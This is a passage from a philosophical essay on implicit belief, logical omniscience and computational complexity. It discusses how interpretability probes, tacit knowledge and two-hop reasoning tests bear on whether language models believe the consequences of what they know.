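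Ben matches the stereotype for believing that 83190 is composite very well. He would say so if asked, would be surprised to see the number in a list of primes, and would turn down a bet that it is prime. On this account, it doesn't matter that he would do a little arithmetic each time. He has almost none of the corresponding dispositions for the theorem about cubes. Someone who can check the factors of 1591 when given them, but can't find them, has only some of the dispositions. Schwitzgebel thinks we shouldn't insist on a yes or no in such cases, and he lists apparent failure to reason correctly among the things that make it vague what a person believes.

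Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions includes drawing conclusions that the belief entails, so failing to draw one may count against someone's believing the premises. If Ben said that all even numbers above 2 are composite and that 83190 is even, but couldn't say whether 83190 is composite, we would wonder whether he understood what he was saying. But nobody doubts that he believes the axioms of arithmetic just because he has no opinion about cubes. The stereotype must therefore contain only fairly obvious inferences, and we again have to decide which inferences are obvious.

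Dennett's own account ties belief to explanation and prediction. We can often predict what people will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them and assuming they will act rationally, which he calls taking the intentional stance. A system believes something if this method captures a real pattern in its behaviour that would otherwise be hard to see. We predict Ben's answers correctly if we assume he believes 83190 is composite. But if we assume he believes the theorem about cubes, we wrongly predict that he will say yes when asked, when in fact he will say he has no idea. So we shouldn't attribute that belief to him, even though a perfectly rational agent with his axioms would have it.

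Dennett and Donald Davidson both accept that two incompatible interpretations of someone may work equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. For example, one interpreter might say that Ben believed all along that 83190 was composite, and another that he believed only the rule and applied it when asked. If both interpretations predict the same behaviour, then on Dennett's account Audi's distinction doesn't mark a difference in what Ben believed, though it could still describe how his memory works.

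The three accounts therefore disagree about the easy truth, but none of them implies that Ben believes the hard one, the theorem about cubes. If knowledge requires belief, he doesn't know the theorem. Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Whichever account is right about 83190, Ben at least knew how to tell whether it was composite before anyone asked.

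### Looking for beliefs inside a language model

Researchers can easily study a language model's dispositions by asking it thousands of questions. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that the usual ways of inferring people's beliefs from their behaviour don't carry over to models. A person who would rather win a dollar if P is true than if Q is true presumably thinks that P is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would want to. Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that models only output text and don't plan far ahead, though this reason has become weaker because developers now run models as agents that use tools and pursue long tasks. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model, which gives them a kind of evidence they don't have about people.

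Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses those marks to produce its output. They give four criteria for counting such a representation as belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, which means that a probe that reads the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true, on topics where the model ought to have true beliefs. Accuracy isn't enough by itself. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes must have picked up some property that correlated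 with truth in the original sentences. A property such as "true and believed by most Westerners" would be very hard to tell apart from truth by measuring accuracy.

Coherence is the second criterion. The representation should give the same answer to different wordings of the same claim, should apply to logical combinations of sentences as well as to simple ones, and should be "logically consistent or near enough". If the model has degrees of confidence, these should roughly obey the laws of probability. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should represent as true the claim that it is either even or odd.

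Uniformity, the third criterion, requires that the same method of reading the representation work for every subject, whether cities, numbers or plants. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity in the models of the time. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in a model's activations that separated true from false could differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

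The fourth criterion is use, meaning that the model should rely on the representation when it decides what to output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. A researcher alters its activations so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

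### How much logic should coherence require?

Strictly applied, the coherence criterion would require logical omniscience. If a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it is true in every possibility in which the axioms are all true, so by the laws of probability it is at least as probable as the axioms together. A model that is 99 per cent confident that the axioms needed for the theorem about cubes are all true would have to be at least 99 per cent confident in the theorem. No person meets this standard, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they don't expect models to be perfectly coherent either.

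They don't say which failures matter most, and this makes a large difference for theorems. Suppose a model is 50 per cent confident in the theorem about cubes and 50 per cent confident in its negation. These add up to 100 per cent, so the model passes the simplest check of coherence. It fails only when we compare its confidence in the theorem with its confidence in the axioms, and we can recognise this failure only if we already know that the theorem follows from them. So a model could look almost perfectly coherent on a list of short sentences while missing nearly every theorem of arithmetic.

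Requiring a model to give the same answer to sentences with the same content raises the problem again. On Stalnaker's view of content, "2 + 2 = 4" has the same content as the theorem about cubes, so a coherent model would have to accept both or neither. Herrmann and Levinstein clearly mean something narrower, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". They also pair "seven is larger than two" with "two is smaller than or equal to seven". The second sentence is slightly weaker than the first, so this pair tests a small inference as well as a rewording.

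One way to decide how much coherence to require is to look at the reasons they give for wanting it. The first is that if a model accepted one sentence of such a pair and rejected the other, we couldn't say what it believed. That is a good reason to require coherence across rewordings, negations and short combinations, but not across remote consequences, because we can easily understand someone who is sure of the axioms and unsure of a theorem. The second is that beliefs should approximate ideally rational degrees of confidence, which would favour requiring ever more logical coherence. But a model that fully met that standard would have nothing left to derive, which was Stalnaker's objection to omniscience.

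Even if a model did well on all four criteria, we wouldn't know whether its beliefs were stored. Using the probe requires giving the model a sentence, so if the probe classifies "83190 is composite" as true, the model may have retrieved this or worked it out while processing the sentence. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers when sentences combine more claims. This would make sense if the network evaluates the parts first and then the combination, in which case the probe would be detecting a judgement that the model had just formed. How much inference a network can do this way is a question for experiments.

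### Tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge, which is something between stored sentences and mere regularities of behaviour. The idea and the term come from the philosopher Martin Davies, writing in 1990. Budding explains it with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It answers "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The network might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might use a single mechanism for all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, in which case it tacitly knows where the tower is. We can't tell which from its answers, but we can find out by altering the mechanism behind one of them. If the mechanism is shared, all those answers change at once, but if the network memorised each sentence, only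 one does.

Davies required three things for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must have meanings. A common cause inside the system must produce the outputs that belong together. The inputs that belong together must share some property that activates this common cause. He thought neural networks fail the third requirement, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. A network's activations for the "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may not exactly match those for the "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that it is enough for a model to represent sentences with similar meanings by similar vectors, so that it processes them in similar ways, even if the inputs don't share an identical property.

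Budding's evidence comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022). In one, they changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. One change to the weights had affected many answers, as Davies's account requires. But Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that such edits are fragile. After an edit that placed the tower in Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". So the mechanism that the researchers changed was probably narrower than the fact about the tower's location. Budding herself calls the evidence preliminary.

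Imagine two networks that test whether a number is divisible by 3. One does the division. The other learned in training to add up the digits and check whether the sum is divisible by 3. A single mechanism produces all the second network's answers, and we need the theorem that Schwarz explained to his daughter to describe it. On Davies's account, that network could tacitly know the rule that the theorem justifies, although it has never derived the theorem and may be unable to state it. The first network gives all the same answers but doesn't tacitly know the rule. So tacit knowledge doesn't require the ability to derive the theorem, and having the axioms isn't enough for it.

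Budding sets aside the separate question of whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. A speaker may tacitly know a rule of grammar but lack the concepts to state it. People also use tacit knowledge for a narrow range of tasks, such as forming sentences, whereas they can use a belief for almost anything. The digit-adding network couldn't use its rule to prove anything else.

### Could anyone list what a model believes?

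Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which aims to build a system that reads a model's internal states and records its beliefs, goals and other attitudes towards statements as they change. A log for a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning, that it is 80 per cent confident that a certain queen move will win, and that it therefore adopts the goal of making that move. Existing methods recover only parts of such a log. For example, a probe usually needs separate training for each statement, so it can't find a belief that researchers haven't thought to look for.

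The difference between stored and derivable beliefs affects whether thought logging is possible even in principle. Chalmers points out that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete list would never end. He suggests recording only active thoughts, or only the most important attitudes, or having the logger answer queries. He also notes that no algorithm can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, which may limit thought logging if a system's attitudes ever depend on this. They would if being able to derive a statement were enough for believing it, because the logger might then have to determine whether a search for a derivation would ever end. This is another reason to prefer Audi's distinction.

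Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. If he is right, the model doesn't know the axioms, so the question of whether it knows their consequences doesn't arise. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what developers trained a system to do with how the system does it. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, and we track the truth on some subjects partly because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This answers Shanahan's argument, but Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it doesn't show that any model has beliefs.

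Others object that belief requires consciousness, understanding or a mind, and that models have none of these. The objection about consciousness is serious on Schwitzgebel's account, because many of the dispositions in his stereotypes are dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprised. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining broader attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat has one of these when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees. Such attitudes are useful for explaining behaviour, but if "believes" means no more than this, the claim that a model believes a theorem is much weaker than the same claim about a mathematician.

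### Which system is the candidate?

People usually know what they mean by "Ben", but "the language model" could mean at least three things: the weights, one run of the model, or the model together with its notes and tools. For a fair test, we also need a theorem that was absent from the training text, since any large model was probably trained on text about sums of nine cubes.

Suppose someone gives a model some axioms and it writes out a correct derivation of a new theorem T. It can use T and answer questions about it for the rest of that conversation, but its weights don't change, so a new conversation starts without T. Chalmers places a network's standing beliefs in its weights and its active judgements in its activations. If the knower is the weights, it hasn't learned T and won't know it unless developers later train it on the result. If the knower is the run, it may well have come to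 believe T. Two people using the same model at that moment could then be talking to different runs, one that believes T and one that has no view about it.

Drayson distinguishes between attributing a state to a whole person and attributing it to a part. We do the first when we say that someone believes the light is coming from below, and a psychologist does the second when saying that the visual system assumes light comes from above. Suppose a probe shows that one layer of a network carries the information that an equation is wrong, but the model answers that it is right. We have learned something about the layer, but it doesn't follow that the whole model believes the equation is wrong.

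A belief might also be stored in notes. In 1998 Andy Clark and Chalmers described Otto, a man with memory loss who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that he believed the museum was at that address before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. By the same reasoning, if a model saves T to a file that it reads at the start of every conversation and relies on, the model and the file together have a standing belief in T, though the weights alone still do not. A file that the model never opens would be like the sheet of paper in Ingrid's desk.

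Many models can't factor a long number in a single pass but can run a program that finds its factors in a fraction of a second. On Dennett's test of swift derivability, such a model would implicitly believe that the number has those factors only while it had access to the program. Disconnecting the program would therefore change what the model believed without changing anything it had concluded. On Audi's view, even with access to the program, the model does not believe that the number has those factors until the program has run and the model has accepted its output.

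## How much computation can separate a system from a truth it already knows?

By the usual measure, a valid conclusion adds no information to its premises. A statement carries information by excluding possibilities, and less probable statements exclude more. A statement P with probability Pr(P) carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits.

If the four possible worlds of Zoe's yard are equally probable, "there is a hen" carries one bit, because it is true in two of them. The neighbour's remark, "if there is a hen, there is no dog", excludes only one world, so it carries about 0.4 bits. Together the two statements carry two bits, because they leave only one world possible. The conclusion, "there is no dog", carries one bit, but the premises already exclude both of the worlds it excludes. In every valid deduction, the premises exclude every world that the conclusion excludes. A logical truth excludes no worlds,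 so it carries no bits.

Hintikka called the problem of how deduction can give new information the scandal of deduction. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes his remark that any clever freshman who is told that deduction gives no new information will ask what point there is to logic and mathematics. It also quotes Michael Dummett, who pointed out that mathematics would then be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper".

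Carl Hempel argued in 1945 that a theorem contains nothing that isn't already in its axioms, though it can be psychologically new to us. That is true, but a computer that stores the axioms also has to derive the theorem, and this sometimes takes longer than anyone can wait.

Wittgenstein thought conclusions only seem new because our notation is bad. In a suitable notation, he claimed, we could see that a conclusion follows just by looking. Truth tables are such a notation for logic built from "and", "or", "not" and "if". A truth table has one row for every combination of true and false among the basic statements. Ana's missed connection involves three basic statements, so its table has eight rows, and anyone can check that the conclusion is true in every row where the premises are. But each additional basic statement doubles the number of rows. With 300 statements, the table has about 2 ×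 10⁹⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*². A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is inefficient, because adding one to *n* doubles the work. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that recognising tautologies is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. So there is very likely no efficient method for recognising tautologies, and no notation that would let us recognise them all by inspection.

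### The depth of an inference

Hintikka's own answer distinguishes two sorts of information. Deduction never increases depth information, the kind measured above, and in first-order logic no algorithm can calculate how much of it a sentence carries. Surface information can be calculated, and deduction increases it when a step brings a new individual into the argument. The standard proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees does this by drawing a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side, which the theorem doesn't mention.

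This explains why some geometry is hard. But it implies, as Hintikka's urn models do, that all reasoning that can be checked with truth tables is trivial. D'Agostino and Floridi think such reasoning isn't trivial, given how hard it is to recognise tautologies. They keep Hintikka's idea of degrees of depth but measure depth by how much an argument relies on "virtual information", which the premises don't contain but which one has to assume temporarily to reach the conclusion.

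Ana's derivation needs no suppositions. She applies one rule to what she already has, and then applies it again. Suppose instead she knows that she will travel by train or by bus, that if she takes the train she will miss dinner, and that if she takes the bus she will miss dinner. It follows that she will miss dinner, but she can't apply either conditional yet, because she doesn't know which way she will travel. She has to suppose that she takes the train and see what follows, and then suppose that she doesn't. Neither supposition is part of her information. This argument has depth one. It would have depth two if she had to make a further supposition inside one of these.

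When no suppositions are allowed, the number of steps a computer needs to decide whether a conclusion follows grows with the square of the problem's size. If suppositions can be nested up to a fixed depth, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, but each added level takes more time because every supposition splits the argument into cases, which may split again. Raising the limit brings the logic closer to classical logic and the problem closer to intractability. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) presents the ideal reasoner of classical logic as one that real reasoners can approximate as closely as they like, given enough computation.

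This is a good answer to the freshman. An inference is informative to the extent that making it requires going beyond the information in the premises. The hierarchy also separates depth from length, since a chain of a thousand conditionals has a thousand steps and depth zero. But it covers only the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and most theorems of mathematics also need "all" and "some".

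### Knowledge within a budget

If deriving a conclusion costs something, one could define what an agent knows as what it can work out at an acceptable cost. In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern and Pucella describe alongside the awareness sets and impossible worlds discussed earlier. Each agent has a knowledge algorithm. Given a sentence, it returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the definition is:

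*The agent knows a sentence if and only if her knowledge algorithm returns "Yes" for it.*

An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every world consistent with the agent's information, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of those worlds. It can return "?" for any sentence.

Suppose that Ben's algorithm checks equations by multiplying, and checks whether a number is composite by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, stopping after ten primes. For "43 × 37 = 1591" it returns "Yes". For "1591 is composite" it stops at 29 and returns "?". If it tries twelve primes, it reaches 37 and returns "Yes". So on this definition Ben can know the equation without knowing that the number is composite, and two more divisions would be enough for him to know both.

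That is the right sort of result, but the definition allows almost anything. It doesn't limit how long the algorithm may run, so one has to add the budget separately. It also doesn't require the algorithm to make even the easiest inferences. Ben's algorithm, for example, returns "?" for "1591 is composite" right after confirming an equation that shows two of its factors. A sound algorithm can still lack warrant for its answers. One could return "Yes" for "37 and 43 are the factors of 1591" because those are Ingrid's lucky numbers, and "?" for everything else. It would be sound because that sentence is true in every world.

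Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical Omniscience As Infeasibility*, argue that any solution has to be quantitative. A rational agent should be able to make simple inferences, and nearly every complex inference consists of simple ones, so limiting which kinds of inference the agent can make won't stop it from reaching everything. We saw the same difficulty with impossible worlds that obey the easy rules. Inferences can still differ in how many steps they take.

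They had already turned this into a test. In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), Artemov and Kuznets start from a formal logic in which one can derive claims of the form "F is known". Its agents are not omniscient, they propose, if every such claim that is valid in the logic meets this condition:

*F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the claim that F is known.*

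A stronger version requires that an algorithm can find the proof in polynomial time, and not only that a short proof exists.

Hintikka's logic almost certainly fails both versions. In that logic, the claim that F is known is only one symbol longer than F, so to pass, the logic would need a fairly short proof of every valid sentence, including every tautology. Widely accepted conjectures in complexity theory imply that some tautologies have no such proof.

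The logics that pass, called justification logics, replace "F is known" with "*t* is a justification for F", where the expression *t* records the reasons. Suppose *a* is Ana's reason for thinking her train is late, *b* is her reason for thinking that if it is late, she will miss her connection, and *c* is her reason for thinking that if she misses it, she will spend the night in Lyon. One rule lets her combine a reason for "if F then G" with a reason for F to get a reason for G. So *b·a* is a reason for thinking she will miss her connection, and *c·(b·a)*, a compressed copy of the whole derivation, is a reason for thinking she will spend the night in Lyon. In general, if the proof of a theorem is long, the claim to know the theorem must also be long, and one can quickly recover the proof from the claim.

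Artemov and Kuznets suggest keeping Hintikka's operator for what an agent could potentially know, and using claims with justifications for what it actually knows. But the test concerns claims that already come with their justifications. They concede that if someone has only the theorem, it is unclear how to get a proof from the logic.

### A known prime and an unknown one

Mathematicians distinguish, without any formal logic, between numbers they know and numbers they can only describe. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1, and Aaronson uses it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* to ask what "known" means.

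A number seems to count as a known prime if an expression picks out exactly that number and someone has proved it to be prime. The number here has about thirteen million digits, so someone could write it out, but no one has to for it to be known. If someone proved that 2^k − 1 was prime for a *k* so large that no computer on Earth could store the digits, most mathematicians would still call it a known prime.

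But then anyone can break the record. Let *p′* be the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1. It exists because there is always a prime between any number above 1 and its double. The description fits exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and one can even write a program guaranteed to find and print it. Yet nobody would say that *p′* was a known prime in 2011.

Aaronson's explanation is that we know an efficient way to get the digits from the first description but not from the second. Given *k*, a computer can print the digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are. No known algorithm provably finds the next prime after 2^k − 1 with similar efficiency. We can quickly work out that 2^43112609 − 1 ends in 1, because the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in a cycle of four. There seems to be no such shortcut for finding the last digit of *p′*.

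Aaronson points out a strange consequence of this explanation. According to Cramér's conjecture, the gap between two neighbouring primes with *n* digits is never more than roughly *n*². If someone proved this, one could find *p′* by testing a polynomial number of candidates, and *p′* would become a known prime by his criterion. But the search could still involve more than a hundred trillion candidates with thirteen million digits each, so *p′* would be "known" although nobody could say what its last digit was. Efficiency in the mathematician's sense is therefore a principled way to separate known from unknown, but it doesn't always match what people can know in practice.

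### From one question to a family

One multiplication is enough to check that 43 × 37 = 1591, but trial division finds the factors only at the twelfth prime. The number is odd, its digits add up to 16, and it ends in 1, so it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Dividing by 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31 leaves a remainder each time, and 37 divides it exactly. This is the worst case for a number of this size, because the square root of 1591 is just under 40 and 37 is the last prime below it. If 37 had failed too, 1591 would have been prime.

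Both tasks are manageable for small numbers, but the difference between them becomes enormous as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 300-digit numbers by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. Recovering them from their product by trial division could mean trying almost every prime with up to 300 digits. Better methods exist, but the best known for ordinary computers still take a number of steps that complexity theorists count as exponential.

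Aaronson proposes that when we ask whether someone knows the answer to a question, we often mean whether they know how to answer a whole family of similar questions in a reasonable time. Someone who knows Spanish or the rules of bridge has a method that works for an unlimited number of cases. "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1591?" belongs to the family of multiplication questions, and "What are the prime factors of 1591?" to the family of factoring questions. A person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring. Although the two questions have the same answer, they belong to different families, so Stalnaker's puzzle about their shared content doesn't arise.

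Someone who knows how to compute two things presumably knows how to do one and then the other. An agent's know-how can be closed under such principles without being unlimited, whereas in Hintikka's logic closure makes the agent know every theorem. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some simple functions, including addition and multiplication, and a few ways of building new functions from old ones, such as applying one to the output of another and repeating a function a limited number of times. The functions one can build this way are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Some functions are provably not among them, such as the one that gives the best move in chess on a board of any size.

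Aaronson considers three objections to this.

An agent who can already compute every function in Cobham's class seems to have no new algorithms to learn. Aaronson replies that she may not know she has this ability, because she hasn't come across a suitable algorithm or doesn't realise that one she has computes the function she is interested in. He admits that this reply moves the problem to knowledge about algorithms, but he thinks it is still progress. Sometimes a person may be unable to factor a large number because no fast method exists, and then we don't need a theory of her ignorance.

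The next objection is that every question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family "is this large number composite?", which people find very hard, and to the family "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find very easy. Aaronson replies that the person must have a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it.

The computation needed to factor 1591 depends on the method used. Fermat's method is to look for a square that exceeds the number by a smaller square. The first square above 1591 is 1600, or 40², and the difference is 9, or 3². The factors are therefore 40 − 3 and 40 + 3, and no division is needed. Someone who knows this method and thinks of using it gets the answer in seconds. The computation separating a system from a theorem therefore depends on the methods the system knows and thinks to use, as well as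 on the axioms and the theorem.

Aaronson's reply also depends heavily on the word "recognise". A program that always prints "37 and 43" is a fast and correct method for the family of questions that have that answer. Having that program isn't enough to know the factors of 1591, because one must also know that 1591 belongs to the family. But its membership is a fact about a single number, and moving to families was supposed to let us avoid such facts.

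The remaining objection is that complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger, while chess is normally played on one board with 64 squares. Perfect play on that board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but a constant number of steps counts as polynomial, however large. So the theory can't strictly explain why someone who knows the rules doesn't know how to play perfectly. Aaronson answers that the constants are rarely so large, and that we can usually use results about growth to explain particular cases until someone shows otherwise.

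For theorems, this objection is more serious than Aaronson allows. A particular theorem is a single case, and once someone has proved it, there is a fast program that prints the proof. Growth rates can show that no efficient method proves all theorems of some kind, but not how much computation a given person needs to reach a given theorem. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of omniscience. He draws a comparison with physics, where black holes are a limiting case that helps people think about gravity and entropy more generally.

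### Finding a proof and checking one

In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a question that includes all of these cases: does a given statement have a proof of at most *n* symbols in a fixed formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory? No computer can always determine whether a statement has a proof of any length, but a computer can always answer Gödel's question by checking every string of up to *n* symbols. However, there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 binary symbols, far too many to check one by one.

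Gödel asked whether a much better method could exist, one that takes only about *n* or *n*² steps. If so, he wrote, a machine could do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. The mathematician would pick an *n* so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to keep thinking about the problem.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* restates Gödel's question in modern terms. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Factoring and Sudoku puzzles are in NP, and so is Gödel's problem, because a computer can check a proposed proof line by line. Gödel's problem is among the hardest in NP, so an efficient method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in the class, and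 P and NP would be the same. Nobody has proved that they differ, but nearly all complexity theorists assume they do.

If they are right, someone could accept the axioms and be able to check any proof of moderate length, yet have no feasible way to find such proofs in general. Ben is in this position with the factors of a 600-digit number. If someone gave him the factors, he could check them with one multiplication, but he can't find them himself.

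A further conjecture, which D'Agostino and Floridi describe as almost as widely accepted, implies that in any proof system some tautologies have no proof of reasonable length. Even if someone gave Ben a proof of one of these tautologies, he couldn't read it in his lifetime, though the tautology would still follow from what he already accepts.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many theorems are easier to find than the general theory suggests. Most people see at once that if 1,001 pigeons are put into 1,000 holes, at least two must share a hole. But when this is written as a formula in "and", "or" and "not", with a separate statement for each pigeon in each hole, large classes of search algorithms provably take exponential time to establish it. They keep trying arrangements of pigeons, while a person counts. Two systems with the same premises can therefore need vastly different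 amounts of computation to reach the same conclusion, because one has a concept that allows a shorter proof.

### What is implicit in a language model?

Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, distinguish explicit from implicit knowledge in language models, but not in the way used so far. In their sense, a model explicitly knows something if it answers the relevant question correctly with reasonably high probability. For example, it explicitly knows that ants have six legs if it usually answers "six" when asked how many legs an ant has. Its implicit knowledge is the set of answers that some algorithm can compute from the probabilities the model assigns to text.

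Some examples concern the model itself. Suppose a user writes "elephant" five times in a prompt and then asks the model to name the five random animals it would have named without the repetition. The model usually can't do this, because it can't run a copy of itself without the repetition in its prompt. But anyone with access to the model's probabilities can delete the repeated words and see what it answers, so on this definition the answer was implicit in the model.

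In other examples, a model can check answers better than it can find them. It may recognise a correct proof but be unable to find new ones, or tell whether a chess move is legal but play badly. Perfect play then counts as implicit knowledge, since one could in principle use the model's judgements about legal moves to explore every possible continuation of the game.

This makes implicit knowledge almost useless as a guide to what the model knows. In the chess example, the model supplies only the rules, which fit on a page, and someone who had that page could run the same search without the model. Taken literally, the definition even allows an algorithm to ignore the model's probabilities, so the factors of every number are computable "from" any model, including an untrained one with random weights. Hongler and Emil do say that they are interested in relevant information, that the definition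 is informal, and that the space of implicit questions is "absurdly large".

Aaronson discusses a similar mistake. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall could count as playing chess, because one can label its states to match the moves of a chess program. He replies that any procedure for translating chess positions into states of the waterfall, and those states back into good moves, would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself, so the waterfall would contribute nothing. He argues that anyone who claims one computation performs another should be able to show it using a translation that isn't powerful enough to perform the second computation alone.

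His condition also separates Hongler and Emil's better examples from their worse ones. They suggest measuring how useful a hint is by comparing how well a model can solve a problem with and without it. The extra procedure only has to run the model twice and compare the results. It contains no information about the problem, so anything the comparison shows about the hint must come from the model. It therefore makes sense to say that the procedure extracted information that was already in the model, whereas in the case of perfect chess the procedure supplied the information.

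Hongler and Emil propose to extract only some of what is implicit in a model. They build a family of games whose scores depend on the model's probabilities, and use them to test abilities such as summarising a text or noticing an anomaly in it. They rule out tasks like factoring random million-digit numbers, and prefer tasks where a partial solution has some value. Both choices limit the games to questions that a model has some chance of answering.

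### How computation creates information

The standard measure of information still implies that all this computation produces nothing new. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) think the measure is at fault because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a learning procedure, both short, but the trained network takes up megabytes. By the standard measure, the network contains hardly any information beyond the rules and the procedure.

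Their replacement begins with the problem of describing data briefly. One can describe a set of data in two parts, a program that assigns a probability to each possible set of data, and then a code that uses those probabilities to pick out the actual one. A longer program may capture more of the patterns and so shorten the code. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that makes the total as short as possible on average. They then define two quantities:

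- The epiplexity of the data is the length of that program in bits. It measures the structure that an observer with time T can use.
- The time-bounded entropy is the average length of the code. It measures what still looks random to such an observer.

A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little entropy and little epiplexity. A long series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program just assigns every string the same probability.

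Both quantities depend on the observer, as a pseudorandom generator shows. This program stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so the output contains only 256 bits of information for them. For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy of the output is close to its full length, provided that secure generators exist. A fixed procedure with no outside input has therefore created nearly a million bits of information for that observer, but this information is apparent randomness, with almost nothing in it to learn.

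Other computations create structure. The researchers took a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1, and updated it 48 times by a rule that sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first one. They did this for three rules that are equally short and equally cheap to run:

| Rule | What happened in training | Entropy | Epiplexity |
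| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 15 | The model soon predicted the row perfectly | low | low |
| Rule 30 | The model made no progress | high | low |
| Rule 54 | The model kept improving with more computation | medium | high |

In each case, the first row and the rule completely determine the final row. Under rule 54, a system with limited time can still learn useful regularities in how the patterns develop, although nobody wrote them into the rule.

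The order in which data arrive also matters, although under the standard theory it could not. An efficient observer who sees two primes can predict their product exactly, but if the product comes first, the primes look largely unpredictable, assuming factoring is hard. Finzi and colleagues tested something similar with records of chess games. They trained some models on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The second order gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. To predict the moves, the models had to work backwards from the position, and the researchers suggest that this made them learn more about the board. With little computation the difference disappeared, probably because the models learned only superficial patterns in either order.

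Epiplexity gives a clear sense in which a system with limited computation can gain something new by working out consequences. It is less useful for measuring how far a system is from a particular theorem, because its time limit covers running the best program but not finding it. If the data always consist of the single line "1591 = 37 × 43", the best program prints that line, so the difficulty of factoring doesn't affect the result. For a long random list of products with their factors, no short program could store all the answers, so the difficulty would increase the entropy.

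## What can language models infer without writing out the steps?

A language model can often answer two questions correctly but get a third wrong, even though the third answer follows from the first two. Researchers study this with two-hop questions. They check that the model can say who Maria's spouse is (Tom) and where Tom was born (Oslo), and then ask where Maria's spouse was born. This last question doesn't mention Tom, whom researchers call the bridge entity, so the model has to identify him itself.

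Researchers ask the model the same question in two ways. They either let it write a chain of thought first, such as "Maria's spouse is Tom, and Tom was born in Oslo", or require an immediate answer, so that any inference must be latent. A model that succeeds only when it writes out the steps has stored both facts and can combine them, but it hasn't stored the conclusion and can't reach it without writing those steps.

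A correct immediate answer is harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might find the year and then the host, or it might say "the United States" because that name often appeared near hers in the training text or because it is a common answer to questions about countries. They therefore excluded questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training. Another control is to invent the facts, so that the conclusion could not have appeared in any text the model has read.

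### Early results

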